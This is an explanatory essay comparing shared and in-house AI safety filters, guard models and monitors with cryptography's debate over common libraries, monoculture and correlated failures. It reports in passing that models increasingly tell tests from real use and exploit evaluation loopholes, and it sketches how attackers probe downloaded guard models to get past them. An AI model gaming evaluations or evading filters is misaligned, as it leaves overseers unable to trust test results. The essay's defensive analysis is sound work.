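# Shared or in-house safety mechanisms for AI systems: what the evidence from cryptography and from deployed filters shows

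## What is shared and what is built in-house

A safety component is a separable part of an AI system meant to prevent, block or detect harmful behaviour, such as the content filter on a chatbot. An organisation that puts an AI model into a product or service is a deployer, whether or not it trained the model. For each safety component, a deployer can adopt a shared component, which many deployers use in the same form, or design or train an in-house component for its own use. Programmers who protect data with cryptography have faced a similar choice for decades and have had problems with both options. Private designs tend to break, but programmers also misuse well-vetted libraries, and a flaw in a common library exposes everyone who depends on it.

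Ryt Bank, a licensed digital bank in Malaysia, built a chatbot that moves money. A customer can type an instruction such as "Transfer RM10 to Mike" or send a picture of a bill, and the chatbot prepares the payment. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *Banking Done Right* that the system served more than 50,000 users and processed about 80,000 transactions a month. A filter first classifies every message as safe or unsafe. If the message is unsafe, the filter also returns the category of violation and a refusal for the customer to read. If it is safe, a second model works out whether the customer wants to pay someone, see a balance or ask a question. For a payment, a third model extracts the recipient, account and amount. Ordinary software checks these fields, and the bank's back-end systems check the request against the balance, transfer limits and money-laundering rules. The customer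 must approve a summary before any money moves.

The bank built the filter itself from ILMU, its in-house language model, and a small add-on trained on labelled examples of violations. When someone reports a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its restrictions), the team adds a phrase to the filter's instructions within hours and later trains the fix into the add-on. Chua and colleagues present in-house development as a regulatory requirement because a bank must be able to verify what data went into its model and when the model changes. They doubt that an outside model allows this.

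JPMorgan Chase, which answers to other regulators, instead adapts its filters to individual applications. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) take small models that anyone can download and train them on synthetic examples of what a particular application must refuse. A bank's chatbot may have to refuse requests for financial advice or computer code, which a general-purpose filter is not meant to block. The bank already uses Fence in tools for employees and customers, according to the same researchers' post *Strengthening LLM guardrails with synthetic data generation* (2026).

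### Guardrails, guard models and monitors

A guardrail is software around a model that checks inputs, outputs or actions against rules and can block or change them. A guard model is a trained model that classifies prompts, responses or actions as allowed or not allowed. Ryt Bank's filter is a guardrail that contains a guard model, but a guardrail doesn't need one. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) separates neural guardrails, which rely on a trained model's judgement, from symbolic guardrails, which deduce a verdict from fixed rules, such as one requiring a transfer amount to be greater than zero. A monitor watches a running AI system and raises alerts, but may not block anything.

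These components can sit at several points between the user, the model and the model's tools, which are outside functions the model can call, such as a payment gateway or a web search. The guardrail in *MAS-Guard* (2026) intercepts user inputs, new tool registrations, tool calls, tool results and replies to the user. A check's position determines what it can catch. For example, a filter on user input can stop a customer who asks the chatbot to reveal its instructions, but it can't stop instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, because those arrive later, in a tool's result.

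Checks on tool calls are the last ones before an action takes effect. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a guardrail receives the model's plan and proposed call, then passes the call, blocks it or returns a correction, such as that a required field is missing. The model may revise and retry a set number of times. After that, the guardrail permanently blocks the call and sends a person an alert with the full history, so the same software serves as both guardrail and monitor.

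A component that works well at one point in a system may do badly at another. Llama Guard, Meta's family of downloadable guard models, classifies text. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that the models' verdict on a command that erases a computer's files will depend on the words around the command, not on the fact that the deletion is permanent.

A filter's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless cases it stops. A guard model often gives its judgement as a score, and the filter acts when the score is above the operating threshold. Raising the threshold produces more misses and fewer false blocks. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) compared four downloadable models and found that the smaller ones could reject adversarial and out-of-scope requests at competitive rates, but blocked far more legitimate traffic. A comparison of shared and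 in-house filters therefore needs both rates.

### Six levels of sharing

Deployers can share anything from a list of definitions to a running service. The simplest things to share are written standards and tests. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes a list of hazards, from violent crimes to defamation, and a test named AILuminate that measures models against it. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the published lists in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* and found no comprehensive industry standard. Guidance for managers is another kind of written standard. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025), which ten banks helped to write, defines "guardrails" as guidelines and processes, and treats software filters as only one way to carry them out.

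An interface lets programmers call different components in the same way. With Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail, for example, a programmer can replace one guard model with another by changing a name in the code (*Introducing any-guardrail*). Deployers who share only an interface may still get different verdicts on the same message.

A software framework supplies the code that runs the checks, and the deployer writes the rules. With Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, for example, the deployer writes conversation rules in a special-purpose language, Colang. According to *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval* (2026), when a user's message arrives, the framework runs the input checks and classifiers, looks for a matching conversation rule, carries out any custom action attached to it, and then allows, redirects or blocks the request before it reaches the model.

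Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. A deployer that downloads the weights of Llama Guard gets a trained classifier with a built-in set of categories. Filters used to bundle their policy, the written rules they apply, with the weights in this way. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also downloadable, separates the two by reading whatever policy the deployer gives it. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which OpenAI prepared with ROOST, a group that develops open safety tools, stresses that a deployer can change the rules without retraining the model. The guide also contains a sample policy on spam, graded from harmless requests up to phishing, which any deployer can copy. Two companies could therefore share the weights or the policy without sharing both.

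With a hosted service such as Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, the provider runs the filter and controls its updates, and the deployer sends it text. A deployer that holds its own copy keeps the same version until it decides to change. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) lists protection from unexpected model updates among the benefits of open tools. However, a deployer with its own copy must also install every repair itself.

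Most real systems mix these levels. *Create Agent with Guardrails*, a worked example from Amazon Web Services, builds a banking assistant on the hosted filter, but the deployer defines which topic the filter must refuse. The table compares it with the systems described above.

| System | Model that does the checking | What it checks for |
|---|---|---|
| Ryt Bank's filter, from Chua and colleagues | In-house model on the bank's own infrastructure | The bank's own list of eight categories |
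| Fence, from Lakara and colleagues | Downloaded small models, retrained in-house | Rules that each application's owners define |
| *MAS-Guard* | Downloaded Gemma 4 model from Google | Risks from a public list by the security foundation OWASP, worded in the developers' own prompts |
| *Persona Guardrail* | Downloaded Qwen3 model | Requests outside the assistant's assigned role |
| Sample banking assistant from AWS | Hosted service | A topic that the deployer has ruled out |

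Even the most self-reliant entry shares something with the others. Five of Ryt Bank's eight category names (violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, privacy and hate) also appear in the MLCommons list, and a sixth begins with "defamation", another MLCommons category. Fence and *MAS-Guard* enforce unrelated rules, but both use models from Google's Gemma family, so a weakness common to that family could affect both. A deployer therefore has several choices to make between shared and in-house, and can decide each one differently.

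The reasons for these choices also differ, and safety is often not the deciding one. The *Persona Guardrail* team needed a verdict in under a tenth of a second and ruled out models accessed through OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces because the network delay was too long. Chime, an American financial technology company, wanted to save effort. In an AWS customer story, which naturally favours AWS's product, Chime's product security lead says that the hosted filter removed sensitive details from call transcripts and that the company didn't have to assign engineers to build its own safeguards.

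### Monitors that need access to the model

For some components a deployer has little choice. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes the developer who trains a model from the deployer who serves it and the user who sends it requests. A guardrail that reads only the text going in and out needs nothing from the developer, so a deployer such as a bank can build one around a model whose workings it cannot see. The bank can also place checks on the databases and functions connected to the model, since its own engineers usually control those.

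Other monitors read a model's internal states (the numbers its intermediate layers compute while it processes a text) or its reasoning (the steps it writes before an answer). A company that rents a model over the internet receives only what the developer chooses to return. François and colleagues note that with partially open models, only the builder may have access to the internal layers. They add that some commercial interfaces return a verdict without a probability score, so a customer cannot calculate how the filter would perform at different thresholds.

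More people can build tools that use a model's internal states when its weights are downloadable. Google DeepMind has published Gemma Scope, a set of tools that split the internal states of its Gemma 2 models into features that people can more easily interpret, and anyone who runs those models can build on it. But Ansari concludes that someone who retrains an open model can remove the controls inside it, while controls on the surrounding platform can survive. A bank that rents a closed model can have a monitor of internal states only if the developer supplies one, and it then shares that monitor with the developer's other customers.

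### What "don't roll your own crypto" means

Cryptography also comes in layers. A key is a secret value that lets its holder decrypt or sign a message. A primitive is a basic building block, such as a cipher (AES is the standard one), a hash function, which condenses data into a short fingerprint, or a signature scheme. A protocol prescribes how two parties combine primitives and exchange messages. The best known is TLS, which protects web traffic. A library such as OpenSSL is ready-made code for primitives and protocols, and its API (application programming interface) is the set of functions that other programs use to call that code. API misuse means calling a sound library in a way that defeats its protection.

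Programmers learn early not to "roll their own crypto", but the advice has at least three meanings. The oldest is that they should not invent cryptographic algorithms. *Doing Crypto* (2014), a post by the Columbia computer scientist Steven Bellovin, extends this to protocols, which even professionals often get wrong. Hardly anyone now tries to design a rival to AES, according to *Philosophies of Cryptographic Libraries*, a 2024 post by the library maintainer Alex Gaynor, yet the advice persists and now covers much more.

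The second meaning of the advice is not to reimplement a known algorithm. A programmer can follow the published description of a cipher exactly, get the right output every time and still write a program that leaks the key. Bellovin's example is a timing attack, in which an attacker recovers the key by measuring how long the program takes to respond. A compiler can also remove safeguards from careful code. If a programmer overwrites a key with zeros after its last use, for example, the compiler may delete that instruction as unnecessary.

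The third and broadest meaning is that programmers should not assemble a system from sound parts by themselves. *Actually, You Are Rolling Your Own Crypto*, from the software company Galois, gives the example of AES-GCM, a way of using AES that requires a fresh number, called a nonce, for each message. A program that uses a nonce twice can reveal the messages and much about the key. SHA-2 is a good hash function but a bad way to store passwords, because its speed helps an attacker guess them. Testing may not expose such errors, since the output looks equally random with or without them. Course material from Tampere University discourages readers from implementing cryptography for a real system "even via a crypto API".

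Microsoft made three kinds of mistakes in its Point-to-Point Tunneling Protocol, which it shipped in Windows NT and 95 for private network connections. According to Schneier on Security's *Cryptography*, the company invented its own hash functions and authentication protocol, made coding errors, and used a known encryption algorithm in a way that cancelled its protection. The firm Counterpane Systems publicly described the flaws in the summer of 1998.

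The advice against building your own cryptography is hardest to follow in its broadest form. Galois recommends using the largest ready-made component that meets the need, but concedes that ready-made protocols rarely fit. Gaynor objects that a blanket ban leaves engineers stuck when no product does what they need. Gaynor also argues that people make different mistakes when writing their own cipher than when building their own storage for encrypted cookies.

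The three meanings carry over to AI unevenly. Training a new guard model resembles inventing an algorithm, and choosing its policy, threshold and position resembles assembly. Reimplementation has almost no counterpart, because Llama Guard has no specification from which a deployer could write its own version. A deployer that wants to use it has to copy the weights. The right verdict from a filter also depends on the product, whereas AES should give the same output for the same key and data in a bank as in a phone. For example, AILuminate accepts specialised advice, including financial advice, if the model adds a disclaimer. Gehrmann and colleagues warn that this may not satisfy the rules that bind financial firms, and one of JPMorgan's examples is a chatbot that must never give such advice.

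Bellovin recognised that the main objection to relying on common libraries is that it can produce a monoculture, in which many organisations depend on the same component and one flaw affects all of them. His reply, borrowed from Mark Twain, was to put all the eggs in one basket and watch the basket, since most programmers would make at least as many mistakes on their own. Evidence can test this claim about how often mistakes occur. For a filter, the relevant measures are the miss rate and the false-block rate on the deployer's own traffic. How the filter fails also matters, because a flaw inside a component needs a different repair from a badly chosen threshold or a check in the wrong place. Evidence is also needed on how many deployers a single failure affects. Using different filters may not keep that number down, because their failures can still be correlated, meaning that they miss the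 same cases more often than independent filters would.

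## Theory: when public vetting works and what a common failure costs

Two arguments, made about a century apart, support shared cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), argued that a cipher in wide use must stay safe after the enemy learns how it works. Cryptographers later argued that nobody should trust a cipher until capable outsiders have tried and failed to break it. Both arguments depend on features of ciphers that AI filters may not have. Even if vetting makes a shared filter better than any in-house one, its failures affect every system that uses it at once, so a lower miss rate may not be enough to justify sharing it.

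### Why ciphers should survive capture

Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, was writing about telegrams between army commanders. Many schemes would do for a brief exchange between a few people, but a cipher that many officers would use indefinitely had to meet six requirements. It had to be practically unbreakable, remain secure without being kept secret, even if the enemy captured it, and use a key that officers could remember without notes and change at will. It also had to suit the telegraph, be portable and operable by one person, and be easy to use.

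Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of the codebooks, tables and machines, not of the key. The danger was that too many people carried them, so the army could lose a secret codebook in any engagement involving an officer who had one. During Napoleon's war in Spain, for example, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French general Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

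Some officers accepted weak ciphers because most orders matter for only three or four hours. Kerckhoffs replied that an enemy who works out the key from one message can immediately read every later message in that key. If the system is sound, the army can recover from a lost key by choosing a new one. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, note that people who quote the rule against secrecy often forget the one about replacing the key. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, extends both rules to any security system, arguing that designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace because every secret may leak.

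### Why failed attacks are evidence

Kerckhoffs wanted ciphers that would stay secure if published, but that alone is not a reason to publish them. In *Crypto-Gram*, Bruce Schneier (1998) gave amateur designers a reason. Anyone can invent a cipher that they can't break themselves, so a designer's own failure to break it is weak evidence that it is secure. It is much stronger evidence if the best cryptographers have tried for years and failed.

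A cipher's survival is better evidence of its strength when the attackers are more skilled. Suppose, for illustration, that one new cipher in ten is strong and that strong ciphers always survive. If the designer would spot the flaw in a weak cipher only 5% of the time, surviving the designer's check raises the probability that the cipher is strong from 10% to about 10.5%. If a crowd of experts would find the flaw 99% of the time, surviving their attacks raises it to about 92%. The experts also have to report what they find. If a spy agency breaks a cipher and keeps quiet, the public record looks the same as it would for a strong cipher.

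Publishing a design doesn't guarantee that experts will examine it. Schneier (1999) wrote in *Crypto-Gram* that experts choose designs that come from respected colleagues, are used in large public systems or appear in the academic literature, and ignore ciphers that unknown people post online. Wide use therefore helps a cipher by giving experts a reason to attack it. Schneier's own team spent more than 1,000 hours attacking its cipher Twofish, including simplified versions. He added that no company outside the military could afford to evaluate a new algorithm alone, and that cryptographers may need five to ten years to trust one. Even a long record doesn't prove a cipher secure, since new mathematics sometimes breaks a design after a decade.

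### Four conditions for public vetting

These arguments work for a component only if four conditions hold:

1. All users mean the same thing by success, so that a failed attack is good news for every one of them.
2. The design is public, and its only secret is a key that users can replace cheaply.
3. Skilled people try hard to break the component and publish their results, so that its survival is informative.
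4. The design stays the same for years, so that old attacks still count as tests of the current version.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Schneier tells of an amateur who changed a cipher each time a cryptographer friend of Schneier's broke it, so every repair produced a new cipher with no record of its own. The cryptographer finally put three different attacks in three envelopes and told the amateur to take one and come back after finding the other two.

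A standard cipher such as AES, which came out of a public competition, fits the conditions closely. AI filters fit them much less well, first because deployers don't share a definition of success. Someone who reads a message without the key has broken the cipher for a bank and an army alike, but deployers disagree about whether a filter should block financial advice at all. They agree more about a few harms, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, so a shared test record on those would mean much the same to all of them. But they may still want different thresholds. Blocking some harmless chemistry questions is acceptable for a children's homework helper but not for a supplier of laboratory chemicals.

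Filters also have no real equivalent of a key. An attacker who downloads a guard model can try millions of prompts on it in private and keep the ones that pass. The deployer can respond by moving the threshold, but this is a single number, and each move changes how many harmless messages the filter blocks. With a good cipher, one random key is as safe as another, and an attacker who steals one learns nothing about its replacement. A deployer can keep an in-house filter's weights secret, but the weights are a large secret that the deployer can replace only by retraining. Kerckhoffs condemned roughly this arrangement, but it has some value, since attackers must then try their prompts on the live service, where the deployer may notice them.

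Many attackers try to get past filters and publish their jailbreaks, but they succeed so often that there are few failed attacks to learn from. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which found that no method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. A good test score is weaker evidence than a failed attack. If a filter blocks 98% of a fixed set of harmful prompts, that is little evidence of how it would handle prompts an attacker selects to get past it.

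Some tests are also becoming less informative. The 2026 edition of the same report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) describes models that more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This is a particular problem for monitors. If a model behaves well only during tests, the monitor has nothing to catch in them, so its clean test record is misleading.

Finally, filters change quickly. Ryt Bank alters its filter's instructions within hours of a new jailbreak, and developers may release several generations of guard model in the time cryptographers need to trust one cipher. The tasks that filters must judge change too. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that the coding tasks AI agents could reliably complete had grown in a year from those that take a person under 10 minutes to those that take about half an hour. A filter's record of blocking dangerous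 actions by earlier agents covers few of the longer plans that later agents can carry out.

The guardrail code that passes a message to a classifier and then carries out the verdict does not have these problems. It has one definition of success for all deployers and can stay the same for years, so the argument from cryptography is much stronger for this code than for the trained model it calls.

### Can a written policy serve as a key?

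A guard model such as gpt-oss-safeguard addresses some of these objections. It reads each deployer's written policy, so the engine is separate from the rules, somewhat as a cipher's algorithm is separate from its key. Two banks may disagree about financial advice and still both want the engine to apply the policy it receives. Outsiders could then attack one engine under hundreds of policies and publish results useful to everyone. A deployer could also replace its policy in an afternoon, much as it would replace a key.

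The comparison fails in two ways. First, policies are not interchangeable the way keys are. Software can pick a key at random, but a person has to write the policy, and a vague or mistaken one will produce bad verdicts however well outsiders have tested the engine. Even with a publicly vetted engine, each deployer must therefore check its policy on its own traffic.

Second, changing the policy may not stop an attack that already works. Suppose an attacker finds that the engine misreads any request written as a legal contract. The trick may work against every deployer, whatever its rules, and rewriting the policy won't stop it unless the new wording happens to cover contracts. A new key, by contrast, makes a stolen key useless for later messages. The policy-reading design helps most with disagreement about what to block, and much less with a flaw in the engine, which all its users share.

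### How often two filters fail together

Suppose two filters check the same input, with miss rates p₁ and p₂. The probability that both miss a harmful case is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the joint miss rate for independent filters. The second is the covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and an event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

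If two filters each miss 10% of harmful cases, 1% get past both when the misses are independent, 5.5% when the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1. If the filters have different miss rates, ρ can't reach 1. With miss rates of 10% and 4%, for example, at most 4% of harmful cases can get past both, which limits ρ to about 0.61.

The formula applies to two situations. In the first, a single deployer puts two filters in a row, and harm gets through only if both miss it. Dung and Mai give an extreme version, with ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together is 0.1 if their failures coincide perfectly, but one in ten billion if they are independent. In the second situation, two deployers have one filter each, and the formula gives the probability that both deployers fail at once.

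### A hundred deployers and one new harm

The second situation matters more for the choice between shared and in-house mechanisms. Suppose 100 deployers face a new kind of harm. If each has its own filter, each filter misses the harm with probability 0.10, independently of the others. If they all use one shared filter, it misses the harm with probability 0.04. The expected number of failures is 10 with in-house filters and 4 with the shared one, so the shared filter is better on this measure.

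But the 4 is an average of two outcomes, one in which no deployer fails and one in which all 100 do. This matters if damage grows faster than the number of failures. For instance, a new fraud that works on ten banks' chatbots may be manageable, while one that works on a hundred may overwhelm the investigators and payment systems all the banks rely on.

If damage grows with the square of the number of deployers that fail, expected damage is the square of the mean number of failures plus the variance. For independent in-house filters, the mean is 10 and the variance is 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9, so expected damage is 10² + 9 = 109. For the shared filter, expected damage is 0.04 × 100² = 400. To match the in-house filters, the shared filter would need a miss rate of about 1.1% instead of 4%.

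This advantage depends on the in-house filters failing independently. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance rises to 9 + 891ρ and expected damage to 109 + 891ρ, which exceeds 400 once ρ is above about 0.33. Beyond that point the in-house filters are worse on both measures, because they miss more and their misses coincide often enough to cancel the benefit of variety.

Adding more deployers doesn't remove the effect of correlated errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance of a group's average behaviour into a part that shrinks as the group grows and a part that doesn't shrink and is proportional to the correlation. The paper applies this split to AI trading agents, whose behaviour became more correlated as capability rose. For filters, the split means a thousand in-house products could offer little more protection than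 a few if their errors are similar.

Squared damage is a poor assumption for some harms. Someone who wants instructions for making a poison needs only one service to supply them, so the damage is much the same whether one deployer fails or all of them do. The probability that at least one of 100 independent filters misses the request is 99.997%, compared with 4% for the shared filter.

| How damage depends on the number of deployers that fail | In-house, independent | In-house, perfectly correlated | Shared |
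|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the number | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Proportional to its square | 109 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 1 if any deployer fails, otherwise 0 | 0.99997 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Independent in-house filters do better only in the middle row. With these miss rates, damage has to grow faster than roughly the 1.4th power of the number of failures for them to do better. The case for variety therefore rests on harms that get disproportionately worse when many services fail together. It is weakest for dangerous information that a user can get from any one service.

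### Where correlation comes from

Separate teams don't necessarily produce independent filters. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study how often several models that learn from one dataset all get the same case wrong. They distinguish errors that come from the data from errors that come from random choices during training, such as the starting weights.

Errors from the data are harder to avoid. If a group makes up a share p of the population, a random dataset of n examples contains no examples from that group with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose one message in 1,000 is in a certain dialect. A training set of 1,000 messages has about a 37% chance of containing none in that dialect, and a set of 5,000 still has about a 0.7% chance. If the dialect is missing, every filter trained on the set has no evidence about it, and all of them may fail on it. Retraining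 on the same data with new random choices won't help.

If the errors do come from random choices, retraining can help a great deal. Cohen and colleagues show that, under a stability condition on the learning method, the probability that all the models fail on a given case falls exponentially with the number of training runs. A deployer that wants its filter to fail independently of other filters should therefore first check whether it has different data. Training its own model on the same public examples as everyone else may add work without making its failures much more independent.

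### Attackers and repairs

So far the miss rates have been fixed, but attackers choose where to spend their effort. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the best-known case against monoculture in computing. It criticised Microsoft's dominance of desktop software and was written for a trade association that was itself critical of the company. According to the summary in LWN's *Monopolies and security*, the report argued that when one system is vulnerable, all of them are. InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* reported its warning of "massive, cascading failures", and Ward's *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk* (2003) reported its conclusion that "the goal must be to break the monoculture".

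Suppose a method for getting past a filter costs an attacker c to find and is worth v at each deployer where it works. The attacker will go after an in-house filter only if v is greater than c, and a filter shared by 100 deployers only if 100v is greater than c. To deter the same attacker, the shared filter must therefore cost 100 times as much to break. George Stults, a reader, made a similar point in a letter that Schneier printed in 1999, saying that a cipher as widely used as DES could justify building special hardware to break it, while an obscure one might get no attention at all.

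Defenders can pool their money too, and 100 deployers can pay for far more testing together than any of them can alone. The benefit depends on how much protection the money buys. With a cipher it buys a lot, because each extra bit in the key doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost no work for the user. A filter's closest equivalent is a lower threshold, which makes some attacks harder but also blocks more harmless messages. Defenders can therefore offset the extra attention that comes with wide use more easily with a cipher than with a filter.

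Defenders of monoculture reply that a shared flaw needs to be found and fixed only once. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) argued, in response to Geer and colleagues, that patching could limit mass failures and that a company with two operating systems has to keep track of the flaws in both. Schneier, who co-wrote *CyberInsecurity* with Geer, later criticised its argument too. His main objection, in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), is that one operating system set up by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert staff. He adds that two systems provide little variety compared with the hundreds of potato varieties that South American farmers grow.

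How much a single repair helps depends on how fast it arrives. In the squared-damage example, expected damage is 400 units with the shared filter and 109 with in-house filters. If damage builds up over time at these rates, the shared filter leads to less damage when its users recover in less than about 27% of the time that the in-house teams need. This is plausible if the shared filter is a hosted service, because the provider can update everyone at once, while 100 small in-house teams would each have to notice the problem. It is less plausible for downloaded weights, which each deployer must replace for itself. The comparison also assumes that a repair exists. Programmers can often remove a software bug completely, but a filter that has learned to catch one jailbreak may still miss a reworded version.

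A compromise is to share the design and vary the copies. In the workshop report *Security Risks from a Software Monoculture*, Birman and Schneider distinguished attacks on how people configure software from attacks on the technology itself. They concluded that a monoculture defends well against configuration attacks, since experts can set up every copy properly, but amplifies attacks on the technology. Artificial diversity can counter some of these technology attacks. For example, software can arrange its memory differently on each machine, so that an attack that works on one copy fails on the next. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Birman and Schneider went on to call a monoculture with automated diversity a very sensible defence.

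The equivalent for guard models would be to train each deployer's copy with different random choices. The argument of Cohen and colleagues implies that this would reduce errors caused by those choices but not errors caused by gaps in the shared training data.

### When a better algorithm makes the group worse off

Monoculture can do harm even without attackers or sudden shocks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed this with a model in which two firms each want to hire one worker from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available on its list. A firm can get its list from its own evaluator or from an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

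If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own evaluator instead, it would get a fresh opinion of the remaining candidates, including any strong one the algorithm had underrated. When the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than the evaluator, that opinion can be worth more than the extra accuracy. When the algorithm is somewhat more accurate than that, each firm does best by using it whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

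The result depends on two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, a firm must do better when its competitor ranks less accurately. Some standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions, but others, such as the Plackett–Luce model, don't. In that model, sharing the algorithm has no effect.

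The losses in the worked examples are small. Total welfare, the combined value of the people hired, falls by about 4% in one example with two firms and three candidates. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, later showed that total welfare is at least half of the maximum when every firm makes its best choice given what the others do. They assumed that no candidate has negative value and that each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. They also showed that no better general guarantee is possible.

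This mechanism doesn't apply to filters. Two firms can't hire the same person, so the second firm's choice depends on whom the first has hired. But when one bank's chatbot blocks a message, other banks' chatbots still have just as many messages to judge, so a deployer loses nothing directly when another deployer uses the same filter.

The conflict between individual and common interest does carry over. In the example of 100 deployers, each one that adopts the shared filter cuts its own risk from 10% to 4%, but if they all adopt it, expected squared damage rises from 109 to 400. Each deployer's choice is sensible for itself, and none of them pays for the extra damage from failing together. If such damage is serious, someone responsible for the whole group, such as a regulator or an insurer, has a reason, which no individual deployer has, to care about variety.

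### Users whom every service turns away

Shared errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this outcome homogenisation and measures it by dividing the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. A value of 1 means no more overlap than chance. For two systems with the same failure rate p, the ratio equals 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p in the notation used above. Two filters that each fail 10% of the time with a correlation of 0.33 would both fail the same person about four times as often as independent ones.

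They first tested the effect of sharing data. Using records of German loans and answers to a US census survey, they trained models for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job or health insurance. Some sets of models learned from the same people and others from separate samples of the same population. Models trained on the same people generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples. Overall error rates were almost identical, so checking each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

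Sharing a base model gave less consistent results. On photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch overlapped more in their failures than models adapted from a common base, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues expected. For both images and text, models that kept the base unchanged and trained only a final layer overlapped more than models that retrained everything. This suggests that two deployers who build guard models from the same downloaded weights may or may not share blind spots, depending on how they retrain those weights.

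Bommasani and colleagues argue that the harm is greatest when someone has no alternatives left. Rejection by every employer can shut a person out of work, which is a more serious harm than the ordinary disappointment of one rejected application.

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, reached a more favourable conclusion about applicants. In their model, each firm makes an offer to everyone whose estimated value is above a cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best. Under monoculture, all firms have the same estimate, so an applicant gets offers from everyone or from no one, and those who get offers all go to their first choice. If the firms make separate estimates, an applicant needs only one estimate above the cutoff to get an offer. With many firms, and errors that are rarely extreme, an applicant's highest estimate is a very good guide to true value. The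 firms therefore hire better people without monoculture, but applicants on average end up at firms they like less.

If 25 firms have 500 openings and 1,000 people apply, 500 will be left without a job however the firms evaluate them. Monoculture changes who they are, and is more likely to exclude strong applicants whom the common algorithm happens to underrate.

Filters have no such fixed number of places. Blocking one harmless user doesn't make room for another, so a shared filter can increase the number of people whom every service turns away. If five chatbots each wrongly block 2% of harmless users and their errors are independent, about 9.6% of these users meet at least one refusal, but only about three in a billion are refused by all five. If the chatbots share a filter, only 2% meet a refusal, but all five chatbots refuse them. The total number of refusals is the same. A refusal is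 a minor nuisance when another chatbot will answer, but the shared filter leaves a small group with no service. That group could include a nurse who asks about fatal doses, or someone who writes in a dialect missing from the training data.

Using different filters gives these users a second chance, but it also gives attackers one. In Peng and Garg's model, the cutoffs adjust so that firms exactly fill their places, so separate estimates don't let extra people in. Filters don't become stricter in this way when more services open, so a nurse and a poisoner can both move from one chatbot to the next until one answers. A common filter with a good appeals process may therefore be better than many different filters for requests where a single wrong answer could be very dangerous. Different filters are more attractive for ordinary requests, where a wrong refusal is the more likely harm.

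Deployers can't detect this kind of exclusion from their own records, because each chatbot in the example has a false-block rate of 2% whether or not the errors overlap. To detect it, someone would have to send the same harmless messages to several services and compare the refusals. Bommasani and colleagues note that this doesn't require access to any system's internals, but that privacy constraints may make it impossible to track real people across services.

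## Case histories from cryptography: private designs, open standards and shared failures

The best-known failures in cryptography, described below, show how private and shared components go wrong and what it takes to repair them, including how long, but not how often either kind fails. A broken cipher enters the record only if someone attacks it and publishes the result. Nobody writes a paper about a company's own cipher that has kept its data safe for twenty years, and if thieves have been reading the data all that time, perhaps nobody has noticed. Shared components that work get little attention too.

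### WEP: a good cipher used badly

WEP (Wired Equivalent Privacy) was the encryption in the first Wi-Fi standard, published in 1997. Its designers used an existing cipher, RC4, which cryptographers at the time believed to be secure. In 2001 Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, in *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, showed that WEP nevertheless failed at all three of its goals, which were to keep messages secret, keep strangers off the network and prevent tampering.

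RC4 expands a key into a keystream, a long run of random-looking bits. The sender combines this with the message using XOR (⊕), which flips each message bit where the keystream has a 1. The sender must never use the same keystream for two messages. Encrypting messages M₁ and M₂ with the same keystream K gives the ciphertexts C₁ = M₁ ⊕ K and C₂ = M₂ ⊕ K. K cancels out when these are combined, giving C₁ ⊕ C₂ = M₁ ⊕ M₂, so anyone who has both ciphertexts and knows one message can read the other.

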